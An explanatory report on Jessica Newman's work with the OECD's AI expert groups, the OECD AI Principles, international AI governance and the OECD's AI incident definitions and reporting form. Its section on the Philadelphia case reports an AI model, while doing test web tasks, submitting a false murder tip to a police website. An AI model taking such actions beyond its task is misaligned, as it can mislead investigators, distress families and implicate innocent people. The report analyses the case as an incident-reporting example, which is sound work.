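# Jessica Newman's work with the OECD's AI expert groups and her case for international AI governance

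## Newman's roles and how the OECD's AI expert groups work

Jessica Newman researches AI governance, the rules and institutions that societies use to steer artificial intelligence. For several years she directed the AI Security Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley. She has also taken part in two groups of outside experts that advise the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy countries that compares its members' policies and drafts common standards for them. The OECD's best-known text on AI is its AI Principles, a non-binding Recommendation that governments adopted in May 2019 and revised in May 2024. Newman has also published as Jessica Cussins Newman and as Jessica Cussins, the name the OECD lists her under.

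### Career

The AI Security Initiative is part of Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which was founded in 2015. According to UC Berkeley's *Program Director, AI Security Initiative (5219C)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, the initiative launched in 2019 and researches how to anticipate and measure the risks of AI, provides guidance on managing them, and participates in governance bodies. The advertised job allots a quarter of the director's time to original research and a tenth to outside policy and standards bodies.

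That advertisement sought a successor to Newman. Madkour now describes herself as director of the initiative on her Substack author page, *Nada Madkour*. Newman has therefore very probably left the post, but neither Berkeley nor Madkour gives a date for the change or names Newman's next employer.

The fullest account of her career is *Jessica Newman*, a profile by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS still called her director in August 2026, so its profile is out of date on at least that point. It also lists her as co-director of the AI Policy Hub, a Berkeley initiative for interdisciplinary AI policy research. Earlier she was AI policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, and research adviser to The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. She holds a master's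 in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School and a bachelor's in anthropology from Berkeley.

Newman's comparative research and committee experience are both relevant to her work with the OECD. CNAS says her research pays particular attention to national AI strategies and how they differ, and her publications include a study of AI principles in the United States and China. She belongs to a working group of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, that is writing a recommended practice for how organisations should govern their use of AI. She has spoken at the United Nations' AI for Good Global Summit and at a roundtable on global AI governance at the World Government Summit. *Speaker Biographies*, which the US standards agency NIST prepared for a symposium in September 2024, also lists her as a member of the U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium and the World Economic Forum's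 AI Governance Alliance.

### The expert network and her place in it

The OECD's highest decision-making body is its Council, made up of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission. Under the Council, government delegates sit on the Digital Policy Committee, which was called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy until 2024. The committee has a Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO). According to the OECD's *About AIGO*, the working party's members are mainly the national officials responsible for AI policy, and they direct the committee's programme of work on AI.

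Newman's groups belong to a separate, informal structure, the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI). The OECD (2024) traced the network's history in its terms of reference for participants. In 2018 the committee assembled an expert group to do the groundwork for the AI Principles. Pleased with the result, it created a standing network in July 2019, and in early 2022 it made the network's group on national AI policies an official body, today's AIGO. The abbreviation can be confusing because the OECD also used "AIGO" for the 2018 group, which included officials and people from industry and civil society.

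The remaining expert groups stayed unofficial. They cannot take decisions or issue guidance in the OECD's name, and their participants do not represent the organisation. The OECD does not pay participants a fee and usually does not cover their travel costs.

Newman's OECD profile page, *Jessica Cussins*, lists her as a member of two of these groups and labels her "ONE AI Observer". The Expert Group on AI Incidents deals with events in which AI systems cause harm. According to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability*, the Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability looks for common ground among risk-management frameworks and helps prepare guidance for companies.

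Under the terms of reference, both members and observers must take an active part in discussions. The OECD sees "no substantive difference" between them in practice, except that members may get priority when seats at a physical meeting run short. The distinction seems to come mostly from quotas. A member country may nominate two experts per group as members and sometimes additional experts as observers. Four stakeholder bodies, for business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community, have a similar allowance, and the OECD treats anyone they nominate beyond it as an observer. Academics have no stakeholder body, so they join if a government or one of these four bodies nominates them, or if the co-chairs or OECD staff invite them.

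Newman's profile does not show which route she took. Her university post does not explain the label either, since the OECD's *Sean McGregor* describes another participant from academia, in the same two groups, as a "ONE AI Member". CNAS and NIST both call her a member of the Risk and Accountability group. The two categories differ so little that this is loose wording rather than a contradiction.

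The OECD does not say when Newman joined either group. The OECD (2022) listed three expert bodies in a March 2022 slide presentation, on classification and risk, on tools and accountability, and on computing power. None had the same name as a group on Newman's profile, so she probably did not join either group under its present name before then. NIST identified her as a member of the Risk and Accountability group by September 2024. The evidence for the Incidents group is that the OECD thanks her by name in the group's papers.

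It is also uncertain whether Newman still takes part. Terms last one year, and OECD staff and the co-chairs decide whether to renew them based partly on attendance. A participant who changes jobs must tell the OECD and the body that nominated her, which may then choose a replacement. Newman's apparent departure from the directorship would have started this process, but the OECD has not announced a result. The OECD marks some people as a "Former ONE AI participant"|OECD, and Newman's page has no such mark. This is weak evidence that she is still a member, because the biography on the page is years old and lists her Future of Life Institute post as current, while CNAS lists it as past. Neither CNAS nor NIST mentions the Incidents group, which may mean that she left it or only that her biographers shortened the list.

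### How an OECD paper on AI comes about

A paper begins with the programme of work that AIGO and the committee oversee. The secretariat, which is the OECD's permanent staff, and two or more co-chairs then prepare meetings of the relevant expert group. The group meets online every six to eight weeks for about 90 minutes. Between meetings, participants exchange documents and comments by email and on a shared platform.

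The secretariat writes the draft, which must accurately reflect the group's deliberations and choices. The experts comment on it, and after the comment period closes they may reopen a question only if the group agrees that new information justifies it. The co-chairs aim for full consensus, meaning that nobody speaks against the text. They can settle for "rough consensus", in which a minority objects but at least half the participants plus one agree. If the group reaches neither, the secretariat may still draw on the discussion, as long as it reports the disagreement neutrally.

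Next the secretariat takes the draft to AIGO, where national officials review it and can ask for changes. The Digital Policy Committee then approves the paper and declassifies it, which means releasing it to the public. Until then, the paper circulates only within the OECD and among those it consulted. Other experts, the secretariat and governments can therefore all change or reject an expert's suggestion before publication.

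At that interval, the group meets only six to nine times a year, for a total of roughly ten to thirteen hours of discussion shared among all its experts. Written comments, which the public rarely sees, may matter more than what the experts say in meetings.

### What a non-binding text can oblige a country to do

Under the OECD's founding convention, the Council's decisions bind member countries but its recommendations do not. The AI Principles are a recommendation, so a government that adheres to them makes a political commitment without changing its own law. It need not pass a statute, no court can order it to comply, and the OECD cannot fine it for doing nothing. The Principles alone do not give a citizen harmed by an AI system the right to sue.

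The OECD can ask governments about their progress and publish a comparison of their answers. In June 2021, for instance, the network's group on national policies published a report on how countries were carrying out the Principles' recommendations to governments. Such exercises work through reputation and imitation, since officials can point to what a neighbouring country has done, and those with nothing to report may be embarrassed. Legislators may also copy OECD wording into a statute, which makes it binding as national law in that country, but other parliaments remain free to ignore it.

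Papers from the expert groups have even less authority. When the committee approves one, governments agree that the OECD may publish it, but they do not promise to follow it.

### The merger with the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 as a separate initiative of governments, with its own experts and projects. In an older version of its page on AIGO and ONE AI, the OECD listed GPAI among the international initiatives with representatives in ONE AI, alongside bodies such as the Council of Europe and the United Nations.

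GPAI and the OECD's work on AI combined in 2024. In *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, DeMello reported on the plenary in Paris on 12 and 13 November of that year, which a colleague at the research firm Emerj had attended. DeMello described the aim as consolidating international efforts and resources. The OECD writes in *AI Risk & Accountability* that GPAI and the member countries' work on AI "joined forces under the GPAI brand".

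This merged two pools of experts into one. The OECD announced on its website that ONE AI and GPAI's Multistakeholder Group "are forming a new expert community". It did not specify whether people already serving in a ONE AI group kept their places, among other practical matters. The terms of reference do not settle the question either, since they are dated 17 July 2024, four months before the Paris plenary (OECD, 2024). Newman's own page is little help. Its disclaimer mentions GPAI, so the OECD has probably changed the page since the merger, but the outdated biography above it suggests that nobody reviewed her entry.

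Work on incidents continued under the new name. The Future Society's (2026) report on a December 2025 governance conference in London lists a GPAI and OECD expert workshop on AI incidents among the events the conference built on.

### Tracing one expert's influence

The OECD's confidentiality practices make it difficult to trace any one participant's ideas into a finished paper. For example, on 31 May 2023 the OECD held an online discussion of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and published a summary, *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI*. Three co-chairs and 14 experts took part under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They agreed to be named in a list at the end of the summary. Newman is not on the list, so the summary is evidence only about the OECD's method.

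The summary contains sharply conflicting views. One written contribution advised against "large, bulky regulatory regimes" and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Another passage, also from the written contributions, said that regulators should move beyond voluntary compliance and could require companies to file risk evaluations. Even with all 17 names, a reader cannot tell who held either view or how many participants shared it.

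Similar limits apply to the expert groups' ordinary work. The secretariat records meetings for internal use and may publish a recap, but it attributes remarks to individuals only with their consent. Participants may not disclose the group's discussions and drafts or use them for other purposes, so Newman could not freely publish her comments on an OECD draft.

Two OECD papers on AI incidents both list Newman, as Jessica Cussins of UC Berkeley, in their acknowledgements of people "associated with" the expert group. She appears with more than twenty others, from IBM, the European Commission, national ministries and the OECD's own staff. One paper credits "oral and written contributions", the other only oral ones. It is reasonable to conclude that Newman was connected with the group while the papers were in preparation and that the secretariat considered her a contributor. The acknowledgements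 do not identify a sentence she wrote or a change she secured. They also do not establish that she agreed with the result, since a group can proceed by rough consensus over a minority's objections, and the OECD may thank the objectors too.

Newman's Berkeley publications are better evidence of her views, because they name her as an author and she shares responsibility for their arguments with her co-authors. The guide *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists her second of four authors; "GPAI" here refers to the technology, not the Global Partnership. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists her third of six. Another Berkeley guide, on AI agents that act with little supervision, lists her second of six, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley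 unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). If a Berkeley guide and an OECD paper make the same recommendation, that alone does not show that Newman brought the idea to the OECD. She may have picked it up there, or both may have taken it from the same earlier framework.

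## The OECD AI Principles and Newman's argument for coordination between countries

The OECD AI Principles are five principles for the organisations and people who build or use AI, and five recommendations to governments. Under the principles, AI should contribute to inclusive and sustainable growth, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, and be robust, secure and safe. Those responsible for an AI system should also answer for how it works. The OECD recommends that governments invest in AI research, support the data and computing resources it depends on, adapt their policies and regulation, prepare workers for changes in their jobs, and cooperate internationally.

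Forty-two countries adopted the OECD AI Principles in May 2019. They were the 36 countries then in the OECD, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

### Newman's 2019 article

Newman was a research fellow at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity when the Principles came out. A week later The Hill, a Washington political newspaper, published her opinion article *3 reasons you should pay attention to the OECD AI principles*. She thought readers would be wrong to dismiss the Principles as one more list of non-binding promises, as she expected many to do.

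Newman began with the number and range of countries that had agreed to the Principles. Governments at the time were wary of international agreements, yet countries from several regions had joined, including the United States. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, called the moment "a historic step" in a speech in Paris and urged more nations to join. Newman compared the Principles with the ethics guidelines that an expert group had written for the European Commission, which she thought might struggle to spread beyond Europe. The OECD had opened its text to any country that shares democratic values. Newman also saw an agreement among 42 countries as a strong answer to talk of an "AI cold war" or of a world in which only two powers matter.

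Her next reason was that the text included human rights and democratic values. She had argued in an earlier article that competition in AI was increasingly about whose norms spread along with the technology. She found American support especially notable because the Trump administration had until recently concentrated on security and the economy. It gave values more weight in the national AI initiative it launched in February 2019.

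Finally, Newman considered the Principles unusually broad and forward-looking. Many national AI strategies dealt mainly with research and development, while the OECD text ranged from growth to safety. It required AI to respect existing law at a minimum and provided for continual assessment, since risks can appear unexpectedly as systems become more advanced. This breadth has a drawback, which Newman touched on only when she noted that every country still had to work the Principles into its own policies. Ten short provisions are easier for 42 governments to accept when each government decides for itself what they require.

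Newman ended the article by arguing that even if only a few of the most powerful OECD countries upheld the Principles through national policy, they might have enough influence over the multinational companies leading AI development to set a safe and ethical standard worldwide. She did not explain how, but it could happen through a familiar mechanism. If a large market sets a condition for selling there, a company that finds it cheaper to build one product than several will meet that condition everywhere.

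Events since then support the first half of Newman's claim, that powerful countries can influence AI developers, better than the second, because those countries can also use their influence to loosen restraints. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A single OECD member therefore has great influence over developers. In June 2026, however, President Trump signed an order that expressly rules out mandatory licensing and creates only a voluntary scheme, under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Three days later he signed a memorandum directing agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit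 how the government uses their products. The European Union also postponed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

### "Decision Points" and the Policy Observatory

In May 2020 Newman published *Decision Points in AI Governance*, a report on what happens after governments and companies adopt AI principles. According to *Research summary* (Wright, 2020), the report began with her observation that the debate focused too much on what AI governance should achieve and too little on how to achieve it. She examined three attempts to put principles into practice. Microsoft had set up an internal committee, AETHER, to which employees could bring concerns about AI. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months to allow time to study possible misuse. The third was the OECD AI Policy Observatory, a platform launched in February 2020 to help countries apply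 the AI Principles.

Newman interviewed people at each organisation, including OECD staff. According to VentureBeat, she divided the period since 2016 into three stages. Companies and governments first issued about 85 sets of principles, then settled on common themes such as privacy, fairness and human control, and from 2019 began to put the principles into practice. She expected those who had made promises to come under pressure to keep them, and warned that companies seen to break their word could face a backlash from employees, users and the public. She also thought early efforts would have a lasting influence because later technology, regulation and organisations would build on them, making them hard to undo.

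Newman answers the complaint that voluntary principles do nothing by arguing that they work through reputation, strengthened by habit. This mechanism works best where employees can protest and customers can leave. It gives much less reason to expect restraint from a government that faces little public criticism, or from a military programme that the public cannot see.

Newman found that governments still wanted global frameworks for AI, even though cooperation was difficult. Officials were looking for evidence, measurements and examples they could use at home, and she judged the Observatory "poised to become a prominent source of guidance globally" (quoted in Global Government Forum's *OECD AI policy unit can help bolster national standards, report finds*, 2020). She added that countries would continue to apply the same principles differently because of their political and economic conditions.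 Wright's summary also mentions culture and infrastructure.

By December 2026, when the OECD posted *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* on the Observatory's site, the Observatory had expanded beyond a library of policies to include a toolkit for planning national policy, a catalogue of tools for building trustworthy AI, a monitor of AI incidents and an index of countries' progress in carrying out the Recommendation. The index suits the third stage Newman described, because it lets outsiders compare a government's promises with its actions. There is no record of her helping to create it.

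The Observatory also hosts a voluntary reporting framework for developers of advanced AI, which has had a less certain reception among governments. The framework grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, an initiative of the G7 group of large democracies. Officials updated the framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues noted that the G7 leaders' texts the following month did not mention the process.

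### How national rivalry could make AI less safe

Newman made her argument for coordination most plainly to Global Government Forum in 2020. She thought "AI nationalism", the pursuit of AI by each country for its own advantage, could do harm in three ways.

Part of Newman's case for coordination is that if countries are racing, some may cut corners on safety and accountability. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, although Newman did not use the term. Suppose two governments both believe that the leader in AI will gain a commercial or military advantage, and that careful testing causes delay. Each would prefer that both test than that neither does. But if only one tests, it falls behind, so each has a reason to skip the tests whatever it expects the other to do. Both then end up with less safe systems than they wanted.

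Newman also thinks nationalism weakens global standards. A common standard is valuable largely because others follow it. A company gains more from compliance when it can sell the same tested product in forty countries than when it must satisfy forty different rules, and each government that sets its own rules makes the common standard less valuable to the others.

The last harm is distrust, which Newman said could contribute to turning AI into weapons. A government that does not know what a rival is building has reason to prepare for the worst, and the rival may see those preparations as a threat. Distrust would also make the next agreement harder to reach, so the three harms could reinforce one another.

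Newman presented these as possibilities and did not cite a country that had lowered a safety requirement because of a rival. Such a case would strengthen her argument. Her argument also leaves out rivalry between companies in the same country, which could encourage the same shortcuts even if every government cooperated.

Newman's remedy begins with a common understanding of what is at stake and what outcomes countries want. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory can help with this. Many governments don't want to undercut their neighbours but lack a tested model for tasks such as buying AI for a public hospital, so a shared collection of policies saves them effort and brings their rules closer together. A race between countries is a harder problem, because a country may know the standard and still gain by breaking it. To remain careful, it would need some assurance that its rival was being careful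 too. The Observatory can't provide that assurance, because it relies on policies and reports that governments and companies choose to publish and has no power to inspect laboratories.

Newman did not expect principles alone to be enough. In the short term, she hoped governments would consult citizens and base their AI strategies on the principles, and would adopt purchasing guidelines, testing, monitoring and accountability measures for their own uses of AI. In the medium term, she wanted international standards and good practices that governments could adopt more easily. In the long term, she hoped for strong regulation across sectors worldwide, "including international law to prevent unacceptable AI uses", though she did not specify which uses she meant.

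### What the G20 changed

China, the other main competitor in the supposed AI cold war, was not among the 42 countries that adopted the principles in May 2019. This weakens Newman's use of the agreement as an argument against the idea of a cold war, because countries on one side of a rivalry can agree among themselves without easing it. An invitation limited to countries with democratic values may even look to China like the formation of a bloc. Two of her reasons are therefore in some tension. If AI competition is partly about whose values prevail, promoting democratic values through the agreement is part of that competition as well as an alternative to it.

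In June 2019, some countries outside the OECD, including China and Russia, endorsed AI principles taken from the OECD's as members of the G20 group of major economies. VentureBeat described the two sets of principles as identical and reported Newman's new finding that the G20 would not have endorsed them without Japan, which led the group that year. The finding supports her broader view that a willing government can persuade countries outside the OECD to endorse its texts.

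China thus accepted the same words, but its endorsement was no more binding than the original, and countries can interpret the same words differently. According to *A multilevel framework for AI governance* (2023), Chinese and Western statements of principle have much in common, including an emphasis on inclusion and the good of humanity, but differences between the political systems of China and the European Union will shape how each applies them. Newman, who studied American and Chinese principles in *AI Principles in Context*, expected the same.

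The G20 endorsement gave American and Chinese officials a vocabulary they had both approved, but no way to check each other's conduct, which the part of Newman's argument about competition would require.

### The American position from 2019 to 2026

Kratsios spoke in 2019 for the first Trump administration. Officials in the second have spoken very differently about global rules. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, the administration rejected what it called efforts to create a global governance framework for AI, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than mainly through restriction. He proposed partnerships among free-market economies instead. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected international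 regulation of AI, according to Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a government can endorse non-binding principles and still oppose a global regulator. Kratsios wanted more countries to join a group with shared values, and Helberg likewise sought a coalition of like-minded economies. He won considerable support, with 34 other countries signing the American statement on AI opportunity, by Tanner and colleagues' count. But the coalition's purpose has changed from agreeing on what would make AI trustworthy in 2019 to favouring growth in 2026.

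Newman had relied on American support as evidence that the Principles mattered. The change shows how much that support depended on one administration's priorities at the time. She expected public promises to create lasting pressure, but that expectation has so far held up poorly in Washington, at least on global rules.

### The US-China talks of autumn 2026

While Trump was publicly rejecting international regulation, his officials were talking to China. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held their first AI dialogue shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit in late September. After the visit, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, confirmed both in *Urgent*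 (2026). Both sides expected to meet again by the end of November.

Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. A hotline is of limited use if the two governments disagree about which events are worth reporting.

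Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that someone approved the system months earlier.

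These talks fit Newman's diagnosis fairly well. The two countries still had an interest in avoiding accidents despite their rivalry, and they began with the risk that distrust worsens most, a misunderstanding between armed powers. The talks give less support to her view of where coordination comes from, because the leaders dealt with each other directly and neither government credited the OECD or the G20 principles in its announcement.

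The limited results also match what Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues forecast in February 2025 in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They described cooperation between the two countries as tentative and narrow, with its most concrete work aimed at preventing unintended conflict from autonomous weapons. They argued that no wider agreement on military AI was possible unless the two countries agreed first.

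### A central agency or a network of institutions

Some people want a stronger institution than the OECD. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, have called for a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states keep their commitments. Newman's account of a race gives a reason to want such a body, because if countries cut corners out of mistrust, inspectors could assure them that others are keeping their commitments.

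In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds, a subject Newman later worked on. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, noted that the call resembled a proposal from the AI company Anthropic. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, pointed out that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so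 without them the new body would have little to inspect.

The two absences may have different causes. China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). It is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Governments that want a single centre for AI governance would therefore have to agree on who should run it.

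Kerry and colleagues consider centralisation premature and prefer a network of overlapping institutions, such as the OECD, the UN, standards bodies and national safety institutes. They argue that AI changes quickly and that no one body has the expertise to govern all of it. With several institutions, one can continue when another stalls, and governments can see which approaches succeed. They point to the internet, which has no central governing body and whose technical standards come from a loose group of organisations. They concede that AI raises a much wider range of policy questions and that engineers had to add security to the internet later.

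Another weakness of the comparison is that internet standards largely enforce themselves, because a computer network that ignores them cannot exchange traffic with the others. A developer that ignores an AI safety standard can still release its model, and may release it sooner. A network of institutions is therefore well suited to spreading good methods among willing governments, but much less able to restrain a government that expects to gain from moving quickly.

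Newman's early work is closer to the network side. She valued the Observatory as a hub for evidence and shared practice, and she did not call for a central agency in either her 2019 article or her 2020 interview. But she also hoped for international law in the long term, which goes further than voluntary cooperation. States can make such law without creating an inspectorate, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted a binding convention on AI in 2024. A worldwide ban on unacceptable uses would be harder to achieve, because the United States and China would have to agree to it and there would need to be a way to check whether they complied.

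## Defining and reporting AI incidents across borders

A country can learn from an AI failure abroad only if somebody there records it in terms that officials elsewhere understand. The OECD set up the Expert Group on AI Incidents in January 2023 to work on this problem. The group has helped produce shared definitions, a common reporting form, and a monitor that tracks real events. Newman has a documented connection to the definitions but not to the form.

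### The evidence of Newman's part

Newman is thanked in two OECD papers on AI incidents. *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*, by Perset, Aranda and colleagues (2023), surveys existing terminology. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, by the OECD officials Perset and Aranda (2024), was published in May 2024 and lists "Jessica Cussins (UC Berkeley)" among 43 contributors.

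Both show only that she took part. The 2024 paper also has a shorter list of experts who gave "invaluable feedback and suggestions", and Newman is not on it. This is weak evidence that others had more effect on the draft.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) does not name Newman among its contributors. Her absence shows little, because only 20 of the 43 people on the 2024 list reappear and the wording of the later list allows for contributors it does not name. Newman may still have belonged to the group, which discussed the framework at four meetings in 2024, and nothing suggests that she objected to it. But no evidence supports crediting her with any part of the form.

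### Five categories of event

The definitions rest on four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event belongs to one of five categories, depending on whether the harm has happened and how grave it is.

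| Category | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI incident | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of the four harms |
| Serious AI incident | The same, but with a death or serious harm; a disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope |
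| AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |

Perset and Aranda interpret the four harms broadly. Health includes mental health, and harm to property includes a company's financial losses and damage to its reputation. Disinformation and hate speech count as breaches of fundamental rights. An incident can occur before anyone releases a product, for example if a developer infringes copyright by training a model on protected material. Deliberate misuse also counts, so a fraudster's deepfake can be an AI incident even if the software worked correctly.

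Each country decides for itself what "serious" means. The OECD modelled its definition of a serious incident on the one in the EU's AI Act. Under the text that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, any infringement of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights is a serious incident, but the OECD requires the violation itself to be serious. Discrimination by a hiring tool could therefore be a serious incident under the EU text but only an incident under the OECD definition.

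### Why the group separated actual from potential harm

The OECD surveyed more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws and found that some covered actual harm, some potential harm, and some both. They also used the same words differently. American and European aviation rules define an "incident" as an occurrence, other than an accident, that affects or could affect safety. On the international scale for nuclear events, an "incident" is a less severe event than an "accident". An early draft of the AI Act counted events that "might have led" to grave harm as serious incidents, but the adopted text does not.

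Separate terms let a country require reports of incidents alone, or of hazards as well, and still use the same vocabulary as its neighbours. The experts first planned a separate category for near misses, in which an AI system almost caused harm and only luck prevented it. Perset and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference with a self-driving car. A car on sale with a known defect is a hazard. If the car runs through a junction and hits nobody, that is a near miss, and if it hurts someone, that is an incident. The experts later merged near misses into hazards because they could not find an objective way to decide how close to harm an event had come.

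Merging near misses with other hazards avoids arguments about labels, but it groups events that investigators can reconstruct with many hazards that are only conditions or warnings. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has classed as hazards a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service about the dangers of AI and Bill Gates's appeal to the US Congress for regulation. A count of hazards that includes speeches is a poor measure of how often AI systems nearly hurt people. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) avoids this problem by classing near misses as incidents and treating hazards as conditions that come before incidents.

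### Voluntary or mandatory reporting

Before the expert group existed, the OECD held workshops and consultations on whether companies should have to report AI incidents. Berkeley is not among the organisations recorded at the two workshops on the draft definition in July and August 2022, so this debate is not evidence of Newman's views.

Participants feared that a legal duty to report would discourage companies from volunteering information, especially about near misses. They wanted a system that put little legal burden on business. But they recognised that voluntary reporting depends on strong trust, since a company that admits a failure risks its reputation. It can also be hard to prove that an AI system caused a harm, so they asked for clear guidance on the difference between causing, nearly causing and contributing to an incident.

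Participants expected most reports to come from people harmed by AI rather than from industry, and they wanted protected channels for whistleblowers. They also hoped near misses would be reported, but a near miss has no victim to report it, and often only the developer knows it happened. A voluntary system will therefore miss many of these events unless companies have a reason to disclose them.

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines. They found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people stop volunteering their mistakes if they expect a fine. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers and other workers. This suggests that governments could pursue both learning and accountability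 by requiring reports of serious harm and offering a confidential channel for near misses, provided that the people who run the channel do not also punish those who use it.

### How the OECD built the common form

The OECD extracted 88 criteria, or pieces of information that a report might contain, from four existing resources. Three were its own: a scheme for classifying AI systems, a portal of product recalls from 47 jurisdictions, and the incidents monitor. The fourth was the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative.

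Perset and colleagues (2025) cut the list to 29 criteria. They kept ten, such as the country and the group of people affected, because each appeared in at least three of the four resources. They added 19 more that they considered essential, including the size of the harm and details of the person reporting. The counting rule is less neutral than it looks because three of the four resources came from the OECD, so a criterion could pass without appearing in any outside source. The rule determined only about a third of the form, and the rest depended on judgement.

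The 29 criteria fall under eight dimensions:

- basic facts about the event (9 criteria)
- details of the harm (4)
- people and planet, including who was affected (3)
- economic context, such as the industry (4)
- data and input (1)
- the AI model (3)
- the system's task and output (2)
- other information, such as action taken in response (3)

The cuts were deepest in the technical dimensions. Criteria about data fell from ten to one, and those about the model from 15 to three. This suits a form that anyone should be able to complete, since a victim of fraud cannot know how a developer trained its model, but makes it less useful for finding out why a system failed. Perset and colleagues accept that authorities may want to ask developers for more information.

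Only seven of the criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the event, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, country, system name, and developer are all optional. This is surprising for an international form, because officials in another country cannot check whether people there are using the product that failed unless they know which product it was. An authority that adopts the form can make more fields mandatory.

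### An example: the false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it completed a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. CBS News reported that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, which was 81 days after the event.

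The tip was most likely a hazard, though this classification is an illustration and not an OECD ruling. No detective acted on it, and no report describes an injury, a violated right or a disrupted investigation. But it could plausibly have led to harm. If it had reached investigators, they might have wasted time on it, given a grieving family false hope or suspected an innocent person. A wrongful arrest would be a serious violation of rights, but several officers would first have had to believe the tip, so "serious hazard" seems too strong.

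Someone could argue that this was an "incident" because police spent time searching their records or because relatives were distressed by the news, since the definition includes indirect and psychological harm. But this would need evidence that such harm occurred, and a few minutes' work at a police department is a weak basis for claiming harm to a community. The case also shows why the experts struggled with near misses. They had meant the term for harm avoided by luck rather than by safety measures, and a spam check on the police's own website could count as luck or as a safety measure.

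All seven mandatory fields could be completed from what was public by October.

| Mandatory field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title | False murder tip submitted by an AI model |
| Description | The events of 18 July and their discovery |
| Relation of the AI system to the event | Direct cause |
| Submitter information | Anthropic employee, police officer, or outsider with knowledge of the case |
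| Supporting material | Press reports and Anthropic's published account |
| Severity | Hazard |
| Type of harm | Public interest, as the harm that might have followed |

The police could not have completed the form before 7 October because they did not know about the tip or that an AI model had sent it. The form also has no field for when a developer discovered an event or when it told those affected. The long silence that is central to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) would appear only if the submitter chose to mention it.

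### What a common form cannot settle

If regulators in Canada and Japan ask the same questions and offer the same choice of answers, they can combine their reports and notice that one product is failing in both countries. Newman valued this kind of practical coordination in the OECD's work. But the form does not require anyone to complete it and sets no deadline.

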